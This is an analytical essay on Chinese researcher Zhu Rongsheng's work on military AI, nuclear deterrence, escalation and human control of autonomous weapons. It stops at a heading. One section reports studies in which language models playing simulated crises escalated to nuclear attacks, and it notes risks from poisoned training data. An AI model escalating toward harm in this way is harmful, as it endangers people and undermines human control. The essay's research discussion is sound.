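# Zhu Rongsheng on Military AI and Strategic Stability

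## Who Zhu Rongsheng is and what strategic stability means

Zhu Rongsheng (朱荣生) is a Chinese researcher who writes about artificial intelligence and international security. He has worked at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank in Beijing. He studies how the militarization of AI (人工智能军事化), meaning its use in weapons, intelligence, command and other military work, affects strategic stability. Strategic stability exists when nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or to race for more arms.

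The bylines of his texts trace his career, and they also show how often he writes with others. In order of publication, the relevant ones are:

- 2020, with Chen Qi, later named as deputy director of CISS: "Why Worry That Artificial Intelligence Will Affect International Security" (为何担心人工智能冲击国际安全), a short article in the magazine *People's Tribune*.
- December 2021, alone: Zhu's *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021), roughly "The Challenges of AI Militarization and How China and the United States Could Respond Together". It covers, among other things, how military AI could turn an incident into a war. Zhu signed it as an assistant research fellow at CISS.
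- August 2022, with Chen Jiashu, Feng Ziwen and Chen Qi: a first study of how well AI recognises military targets and what compliance risks it brings, in the journal *Computer Engineering and Applications*.
- August 2022, with Chen Qi: Zhu and Chen's *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future* (2022), a newspaper piece in defence of China's approach to AI governance. By now Zhu was a postdoctoral fellow at CISS.
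- December 2022, very probably with Guangyu Qiao-Franco: *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), an academic paper in English on who shapes Chinese policy on AI ethics.
- January 2023, with Qiao Guangyu and Su Shi: "The Coalition Politics of 'Human Control' in the Global Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons", on how states line up over human control. Zhu's byline here reads young researcher in the strategic planning department of Qiyuan Lab.
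- March 2023, with three co-authors: Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"), map the scholarly debate on AI and stability and the competing proposals for rules. The author note describes Zhu as a postdoctoral researcher from Beijing, born in 1991, but the journal had received the manuscript in April 2022.
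- March 2023, with Su Shi, an undergraduate at Chang'an University: Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Global AI Security Governance: Trends and New Developments"), comment on a summit about military AI that the Netherlands had hosted the month before. Zhu signed as a special expert (特约专家) at CISS.

The title "special expert" suggests a looser tie to the think tank than his earlier posts, which would fit a move to Qiyuan Lab around the turn of 2023. His current employer is unclear.

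Qiyuan Lab (启元实验室) is an AI laboratory in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Its recruitment page gives a staff of 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*, an article in China Brief, published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. The lab's head, Liao Xiangke, is a machine learning expert and a major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the National University of Defense Technology. The lab has recruited heavily for work on brain-computer interfaces since 2023, and in November 2024 Liao named large language models as its main focus. Its mission statement includes "serving the national strategy." These facts don't show what Zhu did in the planning department, but his study of human control over weapons carries the name of an institution headed by a serving military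 officer.

### The 2020 article and the two papers of 2022

Chen and Zhu's 2020 article appeared in Chinese. On 21 February 2020, the think tank CISS published an English report, *Uncertainties*, subtitled "Why Are We Concerned about the Impact of AI on International Security?" The report is probably the English version of the article, since their titles are so similar, but CISS lists no author for it, so this is unconfirmed.

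The English report opens with the remark that AI is still "weak AI", able to handle only a certain task or a specific issue, which dates the text. Even weak AI can be dangerous, though. For example, a program that only picks out missile launchers in satellite images is weak AI, and a country that relies on hiding its launchers has good reason to fear it.

The 2023 journal article keeps one point from the Chinese article, the worry that a state which doubts its ability to retaliate will feel forced either to strike first or to accept defeat. Zhu and colleagues, citing the 2020 text, add that such a state can also attack the enemy's sensors, use generative adversarial networks (a technique for producing convincing fake data), or deceive the enemy in some other way. They grant that this helps to protect the missiles, but warn that it makes the state's behaviour harder to predict. The warning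 deserves more weight than they give it, because blinding an opponent's sensors during a crisis looks much like the start of an attack.

CISS lists the paper on AI ethics without names, so its authorship has to be inferred. Qiao-Franco (2023), in *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics*, presented the same argument under the same abstract in a recorded talk. She is an assistant professor of international relations at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Zhu probably contributed to the paper, since CISS counts it among its own research and he wrote the human control study a month later with a Qiao Guangyu, who is evidently Qiao-Franco.

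The paper explains how Chinese views on the ethical risks of AI change, using the idea of a "community of practice", a group of people who learn from one another by working on the same problems. It finds that in China this group is fairly stable and draws its members from government, universities and companies, with government actors cultivating and leading it. By that description, researchers at a place like CISS take part in the discussions that policy comes from, but their texts are not official positions.

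"AI for Good" is partly advocacy. Zhu and Chen praise China's "people-centered" regulation, list its ethics codes and privacy laws, and credit the initiatives of China's leaders with "vital leadership" in global AI governance. They accuse the United States of building a "small yard with high fence" against China, meaning tight controls around selected technologies. They also argue that the use of AI on the battlefields of Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine is stimulating an arms race among major countries, but do not discuss China's part in it. Zhu and Chen correctly observe that non-binding "soft rules" for AI are multiplying while "hard rules" with legal force are few. They do not propose a way to get from soft rules to hard ones, and concede that nobody yet knows how to promote global governance.

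### Stability, second strike and the security dilemma

Strategists commonly divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns whether a crisis pushes either side to strike first, and arms race stability, which concerns whether the two sides keep building weapons against each other in quieter times. Ding and Jiang (2025) use this division in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese journal article on how American military AI affects stability between China and the United States. They treat pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation as problems of crisis stability, and a race in intelligent weapons, greater difficulty controlling technology and less openness about arsenals as problems of arms race stability.

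Both parts depend on the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. If enough of its weapons would survive the first strike to do terrible damage in return, nobody gains by attacking it. Its leaders also do not have to respond immediately to a doubtful warning.

Suppose two nuclear states, A and B, are in a crisis after their ships have collided. B has 40 mobile missile launchers and keeps moving them to hide them from A. If A had a 50% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others, 20 would survive on average. The chance of A destroying all 40 would be 0.5⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, so A would have no reason to try.

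If better sensors and image recognition raise the probability to 95 per cent, two launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. A's missile defences might stop whatever B fires from the remaining two. B's leaders then have to consider firing at every odd radar signal, before they lose their launchers. A's leaders know this, which gives them a reason to strike first, even though neither government wanted a war when the ships collided.

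The numbers are invented, and real launchers are not independent targets, since a broken code could expose many of them at once or a storm could hide them all. But trouble can start even if B is less exposed than this. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a survey for the European Leadership Network, translate a Chinese text which argues that AI need not destroy the basis of deterrence, because weakening the credibility of retaliation is enough.

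AI can also strengthen stability. If it gives B clearer and earlier warning, B has less to fear from surprise and can wait longer before it decides. Su and Yuan found Chinese writers divided over which effect will prevail. Much depends on who has the technology, since AI is destabilising in their survey when one state's better AI makes the other doubt its own ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

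A and B could have reached this position without any hostile plan, through the security dilemma. Zhu, citing the political scientists John Herz, Robert Jervis and Tang Shiping, defines this as a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself unintentionally make another feel insecure. If they lack trust and channels of communication, the second state arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Offensive weapons and misread intentions make the problem worse. A may have bought its sensors because it feared a surprise attack. B sees them as a system for hunting its launchers and orders 40 more launchers, which A takes as confirmation of its fear.

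Zhu and colleagues argue that AI makes the dilemma harder to escape because it has both civilian and military uses. A military can train its systems with openly available components, so outsiders cannot tell how much of an advantage it has gained, and they fear the worst. Zhu and colleagues also contrast the nuclear age, when states competed for numbers of warheads, with a competition for leadership in information technology. Inspectors can count warheads, but they have no comparable way to measure what software can do.

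Zhu points out that writers use the phrase "AI arms race" both for the competition to bring AI into armed forces and for the wider contest over research money and talent, which adds some confusion. Only the first is an arms race in the sense that matters for arms race stability, although the second contributes to it.

### Where a military puts AI

Zhu and colleagues describe AI as an enabling technology. Unlike nuclear weapons, which showed their destructive power from the start, AI has to be combined with networks, robots or missiles before it can change a battlefield. Its effect on stability therefore depends on where a military uses it, and it is a mistake to discuss "military AI" without distinguishing between those uses.

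In weapons, AI can steer, recognise targets or coordinate with other machines. Lethal autonomous weapons go furthest, selecting and attacking targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. Critics often object that these weapons may kill civilians by mistake. They also matter for nuclear stability, even when they carry only conventional explosives. Su and Yuan quote Chinese analysts who expect AI to help precision missiles destroy a nuclear force's communication nodes, and unmanned systems to attack hidden launch platforms as soon as they find them.

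The use of AI for intelligence and decision support is less visible. AI sorts images, combines reports and advises commanders, but people still decide whether to fire. This use of AI, together with weapons good enough to act on the information, upset the balance between A and B. It can also mislead the side using it. Zhu and colleagues describe how biased training data can produce bad advice, and how an enemy can contaminate that data to lure a military into a trap. They add that leaders may come to believe the machine will always work and so show off their strength more recklessly.

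Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders, releases or holds back its nuclear weapons. AI could play a modest role in it, such as protecting communications against cyberattack, or in the extreme case take part in the decision to launch. Su and Yuan report an unofficial near-consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist at the strategic level and that humans should keep the final decision. China's official 2021 position paper requires human control of weapon systems but does not explicitly extend this to nuclear ones. Even an explicit promise of human control over nuclear weapons would leave much of the problem unsolved, because B's leaders began to fear for their launchers when A acquired better sensors and image recognition, and A could keep both while leaving every launch decision to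 humans.

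## 2020 to 2022: how military AI could turn a crisis into a war

Zhu explained in two texts how military AI could push a crisis towards war. The first is his own report of December 2021, and the second is an article that he and his co-authors submitted in April 2022 and published in March 2023. He argues his case in the report, while the joint article also includes replies from those who think the danger is exaggerated. Both texts describe better detection, faster combat and misleading advice as dangers, and the joint article adds the pressure to field untested weapons.

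### Finding and destroying the missiles

Zhu argues that AI could favour the attacker by improving reconnaissance, target recognition and strikes. A state that relies on retaliation would then have to choose between attacking first and losing the war.

A second invented example, also not Zhu's, shows when building more launchers helps. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and its enemy can find and destroy each one, independently of the others, with probability 0.9. The chance that none survives is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If the probability is 0.99, that chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. Building 20 more launchers cuts the chance of losing them all to under 2 per cent in the first case, but only to 67 per cent in the second. A state that expects the second kind of enemy therefore has reason to look for other, riskier responses, such as firing on warning.

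Zhu's evidence that AI is bringing this about is weak. He says the choice between striking early and losing comes from RAND, an American think tank, but his footnote cites a 2017 article by Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer and a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In the joint article, Zhu and colleagues cite RAND only for the narrower claim that AI could make nuclear retaliation less credible. Their source, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), drew on the views of a group of experts and does support that claim. According to Defense One's summary, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), better analysis of intelligence could convince states that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable.

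Zhu also writes that AI can make it easier to identify nuclear missile silos. He cites *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), in which Marcum, Davis and colleagues, a team from the University of Missouri, looked for air-defence sites rather than silos.

The team rotated, flipped and shifted 94 satellite pictures of Chinese sites to make almost 900,000 images, then trained an image-recognition network on them. In tests the network was 98.2 per cent accurate. The team then ran it over about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China, where it marked some 2,100 possible sites. Four people with no experience of analysing imagery checked these in 42 minutes on average, about 81 times faster than analysts who searched an equivalent area by eye. The two methods were almost equally accurate, scoring around 90 per cent on a measure that counts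 both missed sites and false alarms.

This saves a lot of labour, but the targets were easy to find. An air-defence site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring around a central point, and it doesn't move. Marcum and colleagues point out that the launch vehicles are often absent, because armies move them between sites or store them nearby. The software therefore found places where missiles might be, which is much easier than tracking a mobile nuclear launcher whose crew is trying to hide it. The same group's 2020 follow-up, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues' *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, also dealt with air defences.

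Ding and Jiang, who wrote about American military AI in 2025, describe the Missouri study correctly. They also cite a 2018 Reuters report about a secret Pentagon programme to use AI to find hidden nuclear missiles, which is much closer to the evidence Zhu needed.

### Does AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Some of the experts Zhu and colleagues discuss think AI could make deterrence more stable. Better intelligence would help nuclear powers understand each other's intentions and make both threats and reassurances easier to believe. AI could also help inspectors monitor nuclear facilities. If a country's silos became easier to locate, it could reinforce them to preserve its second-strike capability.

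The joint article cites the Missouri study again to support its point about locating silos. In 2021 Zhu used the study as evidence that AI endangers silos, while here it supports an argument that AI need not upset deterrence. The study looked at air-defence sites, so it is poor evidence for either claim. Reinforcing silos is a reasonable response, but reinforcement does little for mobile launchers, which survive by staying hidden.

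A more thorough reply had appeared in China a year before Zhu's report. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), argue that AI barely affects nuclear stability, because it cannot remove physical limits:

- AI can only process the signals that a sensor picks up. If a radar cannot see a missile, better software will not help.
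- Drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos.
- Drones also lack the range to hunt launchers hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, and there are too few unmanned submarines to search the oceans for missile submarines.
- Drones cannot catch a ballistic missile in the middle or final part of its flight, so AI can improve missile defence only by helping existing interceptors to recognise their targets.

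Jia and Wang also argue that if enough weapons survive and get through, no government needs to fire on warning, and faster machines do not shorten the time for a nuclear decision. They even expect AI to make conventional war between China and the United States less likely. Each side could already wreck the other's bases, aircraft carriers and radars, and AI would make both better at this, so neither would dare to start a war.

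The conventional half of this argument is weaker. If both sides depend on a few vulnerable bases, whoever shoots first may cripple the other's ability to shoot back, which is a classic reason to strike early in a crisis. Jia and Wang suggest that swarms of autonomous drones might survive and retaliate, but they present this as a long-term possibility.

Jia and Wang's nuclear argument is stronger, though it mostly assumes that drones would hunt for the launchers. An attacker could instead use AI to find launchers in satellite images and hit them with the missiles it already has. Jia and Wang also accept that war could escalate by accident where nuclear and conventional forces are entangled. They quote the analysts Zhao Tong and Li Bin on unmanned underwater vehicles, which threaten both China's attack submarines and its nuclear-armed submarines. Even if the United States were targeting only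 the attack submarines, China might fear for its deterrent and respond forcefully, and Washington might see the response as a provocation.

Ding and Jiang reach the opposite conclusion. They expect AI to help American weapons get through China's defences, make Chinese launch sites and submarines easier to find, and improve American defences against any missiles China had left after an attack. Together these changes could tempt Washington to strike first. Much of their evidence supports this only indirectly. For missile defence they cite Pathfinder, a system that analyses data from North American warning sensors. So far it has been shown to track small drones, which is far easier than stopping a ballistic missile.

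Jia and Wang make the stronger case on whether a disarming strike would work. But deterrence also depends on what governments believe. Geist and Lohn stress that AI's perceived capabilities matter "whether they exist or not". Beijing cannot inspect the Pentagon's software, and the physical limits on such a strike may not reassure it enough during a crisis.

In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief on Chinese thinking, Yuan (2026) reports that Chinese analysts still count damage to the second strike among the main risks of military AI. He also cites a study that found China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, and eventually aims to track American submarines around the world. American planners could therefore come to fear for their own second strike.

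### Hyperwar and the RAND war game

Zhu's next mechanism is speed. He takes the idea of hyperwar (极速战) from John Allen and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who wrote in 2020 that AI would shrink the time for observing, judging, deciding and acting almost to nothing. They feared that a confrontation in the South China Sea could then become unmanageable. Zhu adds that states will rely on machines to make up for slow human reactions, gain time and be sure of responding quickly enough. Once both sides do this, an incident can escalate faster than either government wants.

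Zhu's main evidence is a war game. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, is an exploratory study of conventional conflict that includes a game in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. By Zhu's account, the scenario was set in East Asia, where China and the United States had deployed large numbers of unmanned systems. The players signaled resolve through how much autonomy they gave their systems. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation.

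Zhu reports the central result fairly, but he leaves out the finding that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones. That finding would have helped his argument, because it gives a military reason for keeping people in place. The players' use of the autonomy settings is also worrying. A government that increases autonomy to look determined gives up some control when it may need it, and Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

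One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues write that AI "could" lead to inadvertent escalation, and they recommend more games with other scenarios. Zhu and colleagues are less careful in the conclusion of the joint article, where they write of research that uses war games to conclude that AI draws states into an unavoidable war. The RAND study does not support the word "unavoidable". Its game also dealt with conventional fighting, so any claim that such fighting would lead to nuclear use is an inference.

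Militaries still have an incentive to speed up. Jia and Wang, who are much less worried than Zhu, argue that a force that completes its cycle of observation and action much faster than its enemy can make the enemy's whole system collapse. If commanders believe this, neither side will want to slow down alone. Ding and Jiang cite US military-supported work at Carnegie Mellon University that reportedly cut the time needed for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, which leaves a person hardly any time to examine a machine's recommendation.

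### Bad advice and untested weapons

AI can also mislead leaders who have plenty of time, through the biased data, poisoned data and overconfidence that Zhu and colleagues warn about, as discussed earlier. They add that an AI system may propose a move that no human would have thought of. Such a move may succeed because it is surprising, but it is also harder for the other side to interpret, which can escalate the crisis. In his own report, Zhu considers AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command and control even more dangerous.

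Many of the experts Geist and Lohn consulted also feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Ding and Jiang add that AI for nuclear decisions in particular has very little data to train on. They also suggest that American developers may build the assumption of a hostile China into their systems, which would then tend to give aggressive advice.

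Zhu and colleagues accept that such flaws could make armed forces cautious and slow an arms race, but they think competition will outweigh that caution. A government that fears falling behind will relax its safety rules and may accept weapons that have failed tests or were never tested. Making AI weapons safer would not necessarily solve this, they argue, because policymakers would be more confident about using them, which could also intensify the race.

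Evidence of competition is easier to find than evidence of recklessness. Zhu reports that the Pentagon's spending on AI rose from about $600 million in the 2016 financial year to $927 million in 2020, spread over more than 600 projects. The joint article describes Azerbaijan's success with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, a success that could lead other states to buy drones. Neither text gives a case in which a state knowingly fielded an AI weapon that had failed its tests.

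Zhu and colleagues also report the view that armed forces adopt AI too slowly for these risks to matter much yet. In their American example, filing a request takes two weeks, sharing the data needed for approval takes six months, and getting other departments to agree to run the system takes another six months to a year. Software updates take months more. They add that members of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, complained of resistance inside the military.

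This objection was reasonable in 2022 but is much weaker now. Yuan describes AI as already deeply integrated into military systems, citing the American and Israeli strikes on Iran as evidence. He also reports that nuclear-armed states are bringing it into nuclear command and control. Zhu and colleagues themselves observe that the slow approvals were peacetime habits. A government at war or in a crisis can drop them.

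### The security dilemma between China and the United States

In his 2021 report, Zhu turns from the general risks to China and the United States. He sees four elements in their security dilemma:

1. AI compresses the time for decisions, so a military accident could escalate against the wishes of both sides.
2. The United States puts AI on dangerous offensive weapons.
3. Washington misreads China as intending to overturn the international order, and therefore restricts its trade and technology.
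4. Washington rushes into "decoupling" from China without a workable policy. Zhu's example is the Chinese drone maker DJI, whose products two US departments banned as a security risk. According to Zhu, the Pentagon said in 2021 that tests had found no malicious code in them.

Only the first of these describes something both countries do. The other three are complaints about the United States, and the fourth is more about trade than arms. This is an odd use of the theory, because a security dilemma needs two sides that frighten each other. Zhu does not discuss China's own military programmes, and an American reader could ask what they contribute. The joint article is a little more balanced. It presents the view that Washington treats Chinese AI as a threat while Beijing believes it must speed up to counter American pressure.

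Ding and Jiang describe China's new missiles, drones and electronic warfare as a forced response to American superiority, and urge China to use AI in its early warning, command and combat forces. They argue that better warning would give Chinese leaders more time and make a crisis safer. But they count AI in American warning and defence systems as a threat to stability, and American analysts could say the same of China's systems.

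In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, goes further than Zhu. He thinks "security dilemma" understates the problem, since both countries want AI to change the balance in their favour as well as to make them feel safe. If he is right, removing misunderstandings would help less than Zhu hopes.

### AI on aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons

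Zhu's most specific charge, in the second item on his list, is that the US military deliberately avoided the question of what happens when AI goes onto aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials had promised several times to keep AI away from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2019 that humans would keep control of that decision, and the former defence secretary Ashton Carter said in 2021 that only the president could order a nuclear strike. Zhu reports that the Air Force had put AI on the F-35 fighter and the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber to improve targeting and coordination with "loyal wingmen", the drones that accompany piloted aircraft.

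His sources are an article in the *National Interest* and an item by the defence website Warrior Maven on Fox News. They only weakly support a charge of deliberate evasion, and they don't show that the software has any part in a nuclear mission. A pilot who uses AI to find a target has not handed over the launch decision, so the United States did not break its promise. The joint article also mentions that in 2019 a Pentagon advisory board recommended strict testing for AI combined with nuclear weapons, so the discussion in Washington went beyond the launch decision.

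Still, Zhu has found a real gap, because a government can leave every launch decision to humans while using AI to find targets, as A does in the earlier example. The gap has probably widened since. Ding and Jiang report that the new B-21 bomber is planned in versions with and without a pilot, and they do not rule out the unmanned version carrying out a nuclear strike.

The same question applies to China. Its DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an opponent who sees one being prepared cannot tell which kind of attack is coming. Zhu does not ask whether AI helps aim or command such missiles. He quotes China's assurance that its nuclear forces are always absolutely safe and reliable, and offers this prudence as a model. But the assurance does not cover AI in China's dual-use forces, just as Shanahan's statement does not cover the B-2.

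Yuan finds that the PLA's interest in AI extends to early warning, command and decision-making in both the conventional and nuclear domains. He also warns that if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, AI built for conventional operations can become entangled with the nuclear side. Qi argues that the difficulty goes beyond "controlling the button", because both countries are embedding AI at many points in large systems of people and machines. If Qi is right, both governments' promises are inadequate.

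### Language models in simulated crises

In the joint article, Zhu and colleagues admit that most of this debate rests on security theory and that empirical research is lacking. They submitted it before ChatGPT appeared, and researchers have since begun to test how large language models behave in simulated crises. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared how 107 national security experts and language models behaved in a fictional crisis between the United States and China and found differences, so a commander cannot assume that a model will react as an experienced person would.

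Some of the results are alarming. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that the researcher Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his simulations. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, expected something similar when they had language models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They tried three set-ups:

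- Both sides set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations.
- One side, Red, received additional tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the game ended in nuclear attacks.

League and Dawson suspect that the goals of the game cause the escalation, while other researchers attribute it to the models or their training texts. League and Dawson ran each set-up only a few times, so they cannot settle the question. Their games also differed from Payne's in that players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu.

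Neither explanation would reassure a government that wants to use such a model as an adviser. In a real crisis, the government would probably have a goal and might well tell the model to find a way to achieve it. League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic war games, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. A model that repeats history in this way could give confident but useless advice in a nuclear crisis, which has few precedents.

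## 2022 to 2023: human control and the rules for autonomous weapons

Governments often answer worries about military AI by promising that people will stay in charge of the machines. Zhu examined this promise of human control in a January 2023 study with Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi. Human control requires people to keep enough understanding of, and authority over, a weapon's use of force, but states disagree about how much is enough.

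Zhu and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which proposes controls on a weapon's settings, limits on where an army may use it, and human supervision of its decisions. By these standards, for example, a ship's gun that runs for a few minutes over open sea, shooting down incoming missiles without further orders, is under much tighter control than a drone that spends six hours over a city looking for a certain type of lorry. An officer starts each weapon, but the one who switches on the gun knows roughly what it will hit, while the one who launches the drone cannot know where it will strike or who will be standing nearby.

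States discuss the question mainly in an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one.

### Two camps in Geneva

The study draws on 21 interviews with members of national delegations, the researchers' observations of six expert group meetings, and the papers that states submitted. Zhu and colleagues use this material to describe two opposing camps.

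The United States, which leads one camp, first preferred the phrase "human judgment" and argued in 2018 that no fixed standard of judgment suits every situation. As examples of useful autonomy, it cited the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems, which help people aim at incoming fire. In March 2022 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed a list of voluntary "good practices", such as human oversight from research through to use, and training for operators. According to the study, this camp believes that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet, that today's weapons are under meaningful human control, and that better technology will reduce the remaining risks.

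The other camp wants a binding treaty. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay were dissatisfied with the slow progress of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, and submitted their own paper in June 2021. By December 2022 Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine and Venezuela had joined them. Zhu and colleagues say these thirteen countries want to ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether.

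That description soon needed correcting. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako describes a draft protocol that twelve of the thirteen proposed with Colombia and El Salvador in 2023. It would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and required strict human oversight of the others. This was much closer to the American position than a total ban, although the two sides still disagreed about whether the rules should be binding.

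### Why the camps disagree

Zhu and colleagues explain the split by differences in defence research, in resources for negotiating, and in experience of weapons tests and war.

Their argument about research is that rich countries have invested in military automation since the 1970s and expect it to make strikes faster and more precise and to save their soldiers' lives. Some also expect a shortage of recruits. Poorer countries, they say, lack the data, money and weapons platforms to keep up, so they would lose little from a treaty that holds everyone back. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why these thirteen joined and dozens of equally poor countries did not. Later events also count against a simple division by wealth, since four of the seven states that led the push for treaty talks in 2026 were rich countries (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand).

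Zhu and colleagues claim that the fewer resources a state has for negotiating, the more it wants a ban, but their evidence mostly shows poor states staying away rather than campaigning for one. Some sent a single delegate or an intern, and one official told the researchers that for many countries the issue was not a priority. The argument is more convincing for the poor states that do take part. Some of them appoint people from campaign groups as advisers to their delegations, and a small delegation with such advisers can argue for a prohibition more easily than it can work out what "appropriate" control of a complicated weapon would require.

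Zhu and colleagues argue from history that weak states fear becoming testing grounds. They cite American, British and French nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and a Russian general's statement in 2017 that Russia had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. Palestine's delegation voiced the same fear at the CCW. However, the thirteen include neither Syria nor any South Pacific island state. They do include Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of nuclear tests. Zhu and colleagues don't mention Kazakhstan, though it would have been their best example.

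The interviews do little to settle any of this. The only two that Zhu and colleagues cite individually took place in Geneva on 25 and 27 April 2017, four years before either camp submitted its first joint paper. An official interviewed in 2017 could describe resentment of the rich countries, but could not explain why a government joined a coalition in 2021 or 2022. The authors also do not break down the 21 interviews by country or date. Their three explanations are reasonable hypotheses, and testing them would require comparing the states that joined with similar states that stayed out.

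The study assigns neither China nor Russia to a camp, which is a larger omission. It mentions a 2021 Chinese position paper only as one of several signs, alongside NATO and Pentagon documents, that major powers are adopting ethical guidelines.

### How human control can fail

Zhu and colleagues doubt that human control would prevent accidents at the speed of hyperwar. They expect great powers to hand more firing decisions to machines in order to keep their military advantage, and describe three ways in which accidents could follow:

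- Under competitive pressure, armed forces rush unreliable systems into service, and these fail on a complicated battlefield.
- People come to depend on the machine's judgment and make wrong decisions on its advice.
- AI weapons misidentify targets and hit places that attackers should spare, such as dams, power stations and hospitals. The great powers have no agreement on using AI against such sensitive targets.

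Growing reliance on machine advice is the hardest of these to regulate, because a person still approves every strike. It can also cancel out technical progress, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a machine is wrong about 5 per cent of its targets, and its operators, who know it is unreliable, catch 80 per cent of the mistakes. One recommendation in 100 then leads to a wrong strike. If an improved machine is wrong about only 2 per cent of its targets, but its operators have stopped looking closely and catch only 30 per cent of the mistakes, the rate rises to 1.4 in 100.

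The study offers no evidence of its own that operators behave like this. It could have used one of the American examples, the Patriot system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries with crews on duty shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified both aircraft as missiles. These cases don't show how common such errors are, but they make Patriot weak support for the idea that human judgment is already sufficient.

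The Geneva talks may not even address this problem. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, Alexander Blanchard and colleagues explain that the expert group has focused on autonomous weapons. Its draft text would not cover AI that recommends targets to a person, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. They add that the group's focus on the laws of war leaves little room for escalation and strategic stability, the subjects that concern Zhu most.

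Strikes on protected sites can go wrong in two ways. A weapon may mistake a hospital for a barracks, or it may correctly recognise troops beside a dam, attack them, and destroy the dam, flooding the people living below it. Better recognition would not prevent the flood, because the attacker has to foresee what the explosion will do. In their joint article of March 2023, Zhu and colleagues use the dam example to argue that states should agree rules for particular situations instead of arguing about technology in general. They also admit that an enemy could label military buildings as civilian, and that they don't know how anyone would verify an agreement against this.

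Target recognition depends on data, and great powers have far more of it. Zhu and Su, citing the 2022 paper on target recognition that Zhu wrote with three others, argue that a state needs strong reconnaissance to collect enough good data for recognition systems. Smaller states can buy the weapons but are less able to judge whether they work. Argentina made a similar complaint at the CCW. This gives smaller states a good reason to want common testing standards, which either a treaty or a list of good practices could contain.

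### Three routes to rules

The joint article also compares three ways international rules on military AI might develop: arms control between states, a ban led by campaigners, and norms among the people who build the technology.

#### Arms control between states

Zhu and colleagues discuss some scholars who hope that great powers will restrain themselves. One of them, the American analyst Greg Allen, points out that the United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, when nuclear weapons already deterred attack. He thinks it could renounce dangerous AI in the same way. The comparison is weak, since biological weapons were of doubtful use on a battlefield, while armies want AI because they expect to use it there.

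Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer propose three measures that states could pursue together: a treaty limiting intelligent weapons, a non-binding code of conduct based on the laws of war, and an agreement between the major powers on particular weapons. Another proposal would permit defensive autonomous weapons with a short range, little ammunition and limited autonomy, and prohibit offensive ones. Its supporters expect offensive weapons to be easier to prohibit because they are advanced and expensive. But great powers most want to keep those weapons, and Zhu and Su observe from recent wars that AI weapons need not be very expensive. Range is also a poor test of whether a weapon is defensive when states are neighbours, since a short-range drone can cross the border.

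#### A ban led by campaigners

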